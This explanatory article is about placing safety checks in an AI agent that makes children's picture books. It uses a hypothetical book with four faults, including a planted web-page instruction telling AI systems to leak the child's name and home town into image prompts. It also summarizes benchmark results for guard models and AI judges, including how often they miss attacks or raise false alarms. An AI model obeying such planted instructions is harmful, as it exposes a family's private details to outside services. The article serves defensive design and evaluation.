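One option is to check only the finished book. It contains everything the child will see or hear, so this check has the most relevant context, and a fault that disappeared before the final version can't cause a false alarm. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for general agents, in which a small guard model runs just before the agent delivers its final response, to keep cost and delay low. But that guard reads the full record of what the agent did, because an agent can act unsafely midway and still give a harmless-looking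 answer. A finished picture book has no such record, so if the agent put the child's home town into an image prompt and the generator ignored it, a check of the book alone would miss it.

A developer could also rely on the image service's own checks, which require no extra work and can stop a request before the service draws anything. *One Sentence, One Drama* (2026) largely takes this approach in a system that turns one sentence into a short video drama. The scriptwriting model has instructions in its prompt to keep death and injury restrained, and commercial generators with their own filters make the images and video. According to the paper, the system's reviewer loops could also apply safety criteria. *ViMax* (2026), another video system, also restricts content through the scriptwriter's prompt, which has a rule against revealing outfits. Its vision-model judge compares two candidates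 for each storyboard picture on consistency, spatial logic and fit with the script.

This may be enough for a general audience. But for the fox book, the service doesn't have the child's age or, usually, the rest of the story, and it can't protect the app's own files.

The most cautious option is to check at every handover, which can stop a fault before the next stage copies it. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), a paper on live video editing, sets out checks before, during and after generation. It also recommends attaching the first safety decision to the request, so that later prompt expansion doesn't add something the decision ruled out. Checking at every handover adds delay, expense and false alarms, and some of the extra checks may only repeat one another's mistakes.

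### Four faults in one book

Suppose a single copy of the fox book has four faults:

- **A violent scene.** The fox page describes hunting, and page 10 of the story has hounds catching an old fox.
- **A planted instruction.** Small print on the fox page tells AI systems to put the reader's name and home town in every picture.
- **A bad file path.** The model writes a file name that points outside the pictures folder.
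- **Two pages that are harmful only together.** On page 8, Fern and her brother slide on a frozen pond. The text of page 9 says, "They walked home past a hole in the ice," but the storyboard lists only Fern.

| Fault | First visible | Last cheap place to stop it | Cost of catching it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent scene | Story | Tool call | A wasted picture |
| Planted instruction | Fox page | Tool call | An outside company has the family's details |
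| Bad file path | Tool call | Tool call | A file to restore, if there is a backup |
| Two pages together | Storyboard | Storyboard | At least one wasted picture |

A check on the story would easily find the violent scene, and "caught" could still be changed to "chased" at that point. A check on the finished picture would also find the scene and would cost a few extra cents.

The planted instruction is easiest to recognize on the fox page, but a filter there may miss it. The tool call is the last point at which a check can prevent lasting harm, because deleting the picture doesn't remove the private details from the image service. A rule against private data in prompts works there even if nobody recognized the instruction.

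The file path doesn't exist until the model writes the tool call, so care with the story wouldn't prevent an unsafe path. The tool handler can use exact rules to block it.

On the pond pages, only a check with access to both scenes could detect that the brother has vanished. The storyboard is the best place for it, since adding his name is easy there. If the storyboard lists both cubs but the generator leaves one out, the fault first appears in the assembled book.

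A check on the finished book alone would stop two of the four faults in time. The image service might stop the violent scene, but would probably allow the rest. Checking every handover could stop all four, though a story check can do nothing about the file path and an image check can do little about the pond. Checks are particularly important on the whole storyboard, the tool call and the assembled book. Individual pictures also need a check, because the generator might add something the prompt didn't ask for.

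### ToolSafe's check before each tool call

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, provide some of the most detailed evidence on checking tool calls. Their guard model, TS-Guard, runs before each call. It receives the user's request, the agent's actions so far, the results of those actions, the proposed call and the descriptions of the available tools. After a short written analysis, it answers three questions:

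1. Is the user's request harmful?
2. Is the proposed call connected to an attack from a third party, such as an instruction in a web page?
3. Is the call safe, controversial or unsafe?

The researchers trained TS-Guard from a general model with 7 billion parameters. In training, each wrong answer took away a third of the reward, so TS-Guard had to identify both the danger and its source. A second component, TS-Flow, sends TS-Guard's analysis to the agent when a call looks unsafe. The agent can then choose another action instead of abandoning the task.

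To test the guard, Mou and colleagues labelled individual tool calls from three existing benchmarks, with 731 from AgentHarm, 5,237 from Agent Security Bench (ASB) and 1,220 from AgentDojo. AgentHarm contains harmful requests, while ASB covers fields such as finance and medicine, with attacks in either the user's request or a tool's output.

TS-Guard caught between 89% and 97% of the unsafe calls, depending on the benchmark, when its middle rating, "controversial", counted as an alarm. On AgentDojo, the share it caught fell from 89% to 53% when only an "unsafe" rating counted, so a developer who ignored "controversial" ratings would lose much of the protection.

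GPT-4o, as the guard, caught every unsafe call on AgentDojo. But its overall accuracy of 55.7% implies that it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones, compared with about 7% for TS-Guard. Many of the guards tended to treat a harmless call as unsafe once a planted instruction appeared anywhere in the history.

The researchers then tested the guard with live agents. The table shows the results for an agent running on GPT-4o. The version that stops the agent used TS-Guard together with a separate input filter.

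| Test | Result | No guard | Stop the agent | Send feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | 56.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo | User's tasks completed | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| ASB, attack in the request | Attacks that succeeded | 82.3% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| ASB, attack in the request | User's tasks completed | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| ASB, attack in tool output | Attacks that succeeded | 80.0% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
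| ASB, attack in tool output | User's tasks completed | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |

Stopping the agent was slightly safer, but sending it feedback let it finish far more of the work on two of the three tests. An unguarded agent often wasted steps on the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, feedback reduced the average number of steps from 6.4 to 3.8.

Across these three tests, each run with two agents, feedback lowered attack success by an average of 65 percentage points and raised task completion by about 7. The paper's summary gives the gain in useful work as about 10%.

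The content of the feedback also mattered. In one ASB test with the second agent, attacks succeeded 7% of the time when the agent received the full analysis and 26% when it received only the safety rating. Hiding the reason for a refusal may still make sense for the model that writes a new scene, because "too much blood" may just teach it to avoid the word "blood", whereas "this instruction came from a web page, not the parent" directs an agent back to its task. Mou and colleagues didn't test agents that reword image prompts, so this distinction is an inference.

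*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested TS-Guard with a newer agent while developing a rival guard. On AgentDojo, TS-Guard reduced successful attacks from 25.1% to 6.2%, and task completion rose from 89.7% to 92.8%. On AgentHarm, it reduced the score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 5.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 58.4%. The rival guard reduced the malicious-action score further, to 3.4, but completion fell to 52.8%. The effect on useful work therefore depends on the tasks, and it can be negative when harmless tasks resemble harmful ones.

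These benchmarks cover work such as banking, travel booking and office messages. They support placing a check before each tool call, but they don't measure whether a guard can recognize a scene that would frighten a seven-year-old.

### Step-by-step checks in media agents

Some agents that make pictures and videos already check their work between stages, mainly for quality. *VibeVideoAgent* (2026) describes an unusually thorough set of checks for videos made with code. Before production, the agent lists the user's requirements, and a program confirms that each one quotes the request word for word. The agent then identifies the requirement that would force the most rework if it failed, and makes the smallest preview that can test it. Later, it checks the order of shots on a rough cut. If a check fails, it remakes only the affected part and rechecks the neighbouring shots.

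Most of this could also work for the fox book. Quoting "for a seven-year-old" in a requirement would keep the child's age from getting lost between the request and the image prompts. The app could also draw the riskiest page first, so that an unsuitable scene wastes one picture instead of twelve.

*MUSE* (2026), which makes illustrated stories, checks the layout of a scene before drawing it and uses a critic to look for visual faults afterward. Its planner also fills in a field listing what must not happen yet, to keep later events from appearing in an earlier scene. The same field could hold an instruction for the generator to leave the hounds out of page 5. *VISTA* (2026) keeps records that connect each video clip to its plan, and a person approves or discards each proposed revision after seeing exactly what would change.

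A developer who runs the image model can check a picture before it is complete. *InGuard* (2026) estimates partway through generation what the final image will look like, and stops if the estimate seems unsafe. It reports accuracy comparable to a check on the finished image, while skipping at least half the generation steps for the requests it stops. An app that uses an outside service usually can't do this, because it receives only the finished picture.

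### The cost of sixty checks

Now suppose the app runs five checks on each of its twelve pages, and each check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless material. If the mistakes are independent and any block interrupts the book, the share of harmless books interrupted is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

The checks would wrongly interrupt a harmless book for nearly half of all parents. To reduce that share to 5%, each of the sixty checks could wrongly block only about 1 harmless item in 1,200.

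| False positive rate per check | Books interrupted with 15 checks | Books interrupted with 60 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% |
| 4% | 46% | 91% |

False positives in a real book would probably cluster, as other faults do. If one check flagged Fern's red scarf as blood, several others might flag it too, so the false positives would fall in fewer books.

A 1% rate may also be optimistic. On 379 harmless actions, three of Yang's AI judges had false positive rates of 1.1%, 4.2% and 4.7%. Two collections of verdicts, recorded as coming from the same version of a model, had rates of 1.6% and 20.1%. The researcher had presented the cases and run the sessions differently, so a rate measured in one setup may not hold in another. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors, which test an agent's recorded actions against strict rules, raised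 an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs.

The position of a check can also affect its error rate. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards for agents that control a physical or simulated body. Llama Guard, a widely used safety model, wrongly flagged 18.39% of safe tasks when it checked the agent's plans, but 2.68% at the earlier perception stage. A developer therefore needs to measure a check's error rate at the stage where it will run.

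The delays also add up. Zheng and colleagues measured 0.92 seconds per TS-Guard check, so sixty checks in a row would take about 55 seconds. Checking all twelve pages in parallel would cut that to about 5 seconds if the app had enough computing power.

### Why a second judge may add less than expected

The false alarms might be worth it if each new check caught many faults the others missed. Yang tested this on 560 dangerous agent actions, such as deleting data or exposing passwords, using AI judges and 174 text-matching rules. The table shows how often two checks missed the same action and how often they would have done so if their mistakes were independent.

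| Pair | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Each AI judge missed about half of the actions the other missed, and choosing judges from different companies helped little. The rules and the judge rarely failed on the same action. But rules only work on problems their writers anticipated, and Yang's rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in an unfamiliar area. On another team's dataset, every check missed most cases, and the rules and judges shared more of their mistakes.

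Making one check more accurate didn't always help. Extra rules cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three AI judges had missed.

These actions were commands rather than bedtime scenes, and nobody adapted them to defeat the checks. The results still suggest that a developer should have checks examine different material before adding more judges of the same material. In OpenAI's tests, for example, a prompt check and an image check made nearly independent mistakes.

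### How to interrupt fewer books

Repairing a failed page instead of rejecting the whole book helps most. With five checks per page, each with a 1% false positive rate, a harmless page has about a 4.9% chance of failing. If the app replaces the scene once, and the new version has the same chance of failing independently of the first, only about 0.24% of harmless pages will fail twice. The share of harmless books that fail drops from 45% to about 3%. The app draws an average of 0.6 extra pictures per book, which costs less than 2 cents at the earlier example price. Repair helps less if the false alarm comes from something on every page, such as the red scarf.

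Exact checks should run before judgement checks. A correctly written rule never rejects a valid page number, so exact checks add almost no false positives. They also save money, because a storyboard with the wrong number of scenes can go back for repair before a model judges it. If two of the five checks on each page are exact, 36 judgement checks remain per book, and the share of interrupted books falls to 30% even without repairs.

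Giving the moderator more of the story can prevent false alarms. A picture of a cub lying motionless looks alarming without the accompanying line, "Let's play statues!" In the tests on embodied agents, adding the agent's camera image to the text lowered one guard's false positive rate from 26.76% to 18.12% and raised the share of safe tasks the agent completed from 45.15% to 50.67%. But the extra context also made the warning signs less prominent and let more attacks through.

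The app can limit that risk with rules for what context can justify. The story can explain why a fox is lying still, but no story should make nudity acceptable in this book. Facts such as the reader's age should come from the app's own records. The moderator should treat the story as untrusted text, since someone could plant an instruction in it to approve the page.

### A recommended arrangement

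The arrangement below is for an app that follows the same steps for every book. The arrangement uses 15 judgement checks: one on the request, one on the storyboard, twelve on the pictures and one on the assembled book.

| Step | What the app does | On failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request and web page | Checks the request, removes the child's name and treats the fox page as untrusted | Asks the parent to reword, or uses stored fox facts | Evidence that models still follow some planted instructions; the rest is reasoning |
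| 2. Storyboard | Counts the scenes in code, then checks the story and all twelve scenes together | Repairs the scene or passage | Mostly reasoning |
| 3. Tool call | Uses exact rules, fixed settings and a ban on private data | Blocks the call | Known software flaws and tests of agent security |
| 4. Service | Uses the service's strictest suitable filter | Allows one new scene | Companies' own tests, on other prompts |
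| 5. Each picture | Checks the picture along with its page's text and the reader's age | Allows one new scene, then uses a plain background | Tests of image checks; the value of story context is less certain |
| 6. Assembled book | Checks words and pictures in reading order | Repairs the page and rechecks its neighbours, then asks a person | Small tests on video; reasoning for picture books |
| 7. Release and storage | Encodes text, checks files and keeps untrusted text out of the agent's memory | Blocks, and sends public books to a person | Software practice; reasoning for memory |

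The story doesn't get a separate check, because the storyboard check reads it before the app pays for any pictures. Step 3 also has no AI judge, because the developer's code already decides which tools run. An agent that chooses its own tools should have a guard like TS-Guard at that step, which gives feedback instead of stopping the agent automatically. It should also have limits, such as CaMeL's, on what untrusted text can do.

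At a 1% false positive rate, about 14% of harmless books would need at least one repair, and about 0.15% would fail the same check twice. At 4%, nearly half would need a repair, and about 2.4% would fail the same check twice. The developer should measure the false positive rate before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

Reviewers will also miss errors. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) found that human review removed all 6 errors about a person's identity from AI-written hiring material, but only 133 of 244 unsupported additions. A plausible but wrong detail in a picture book, such as the missing brother, could be just as easy to overlook. The app should therefore show the reviewer the neighbouring pages and the reason for the alarm along with the picture.

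Finally, the app should keep a record of each decision. OWASP recommends logging model output and monitoring it for unusual patterns. *SANA-Streaming* suggests storing the safety decision and the versions of the model and policy, while keeping as little private data as possible. The app should record the version that answered, because in Yang's study a different version from the one requested handled 50 of one judge's 112 batches, usually with no other sign of the change. With that record, the developer can rerun test books containing the four faults whenever the model changes and see which checks still catch them.
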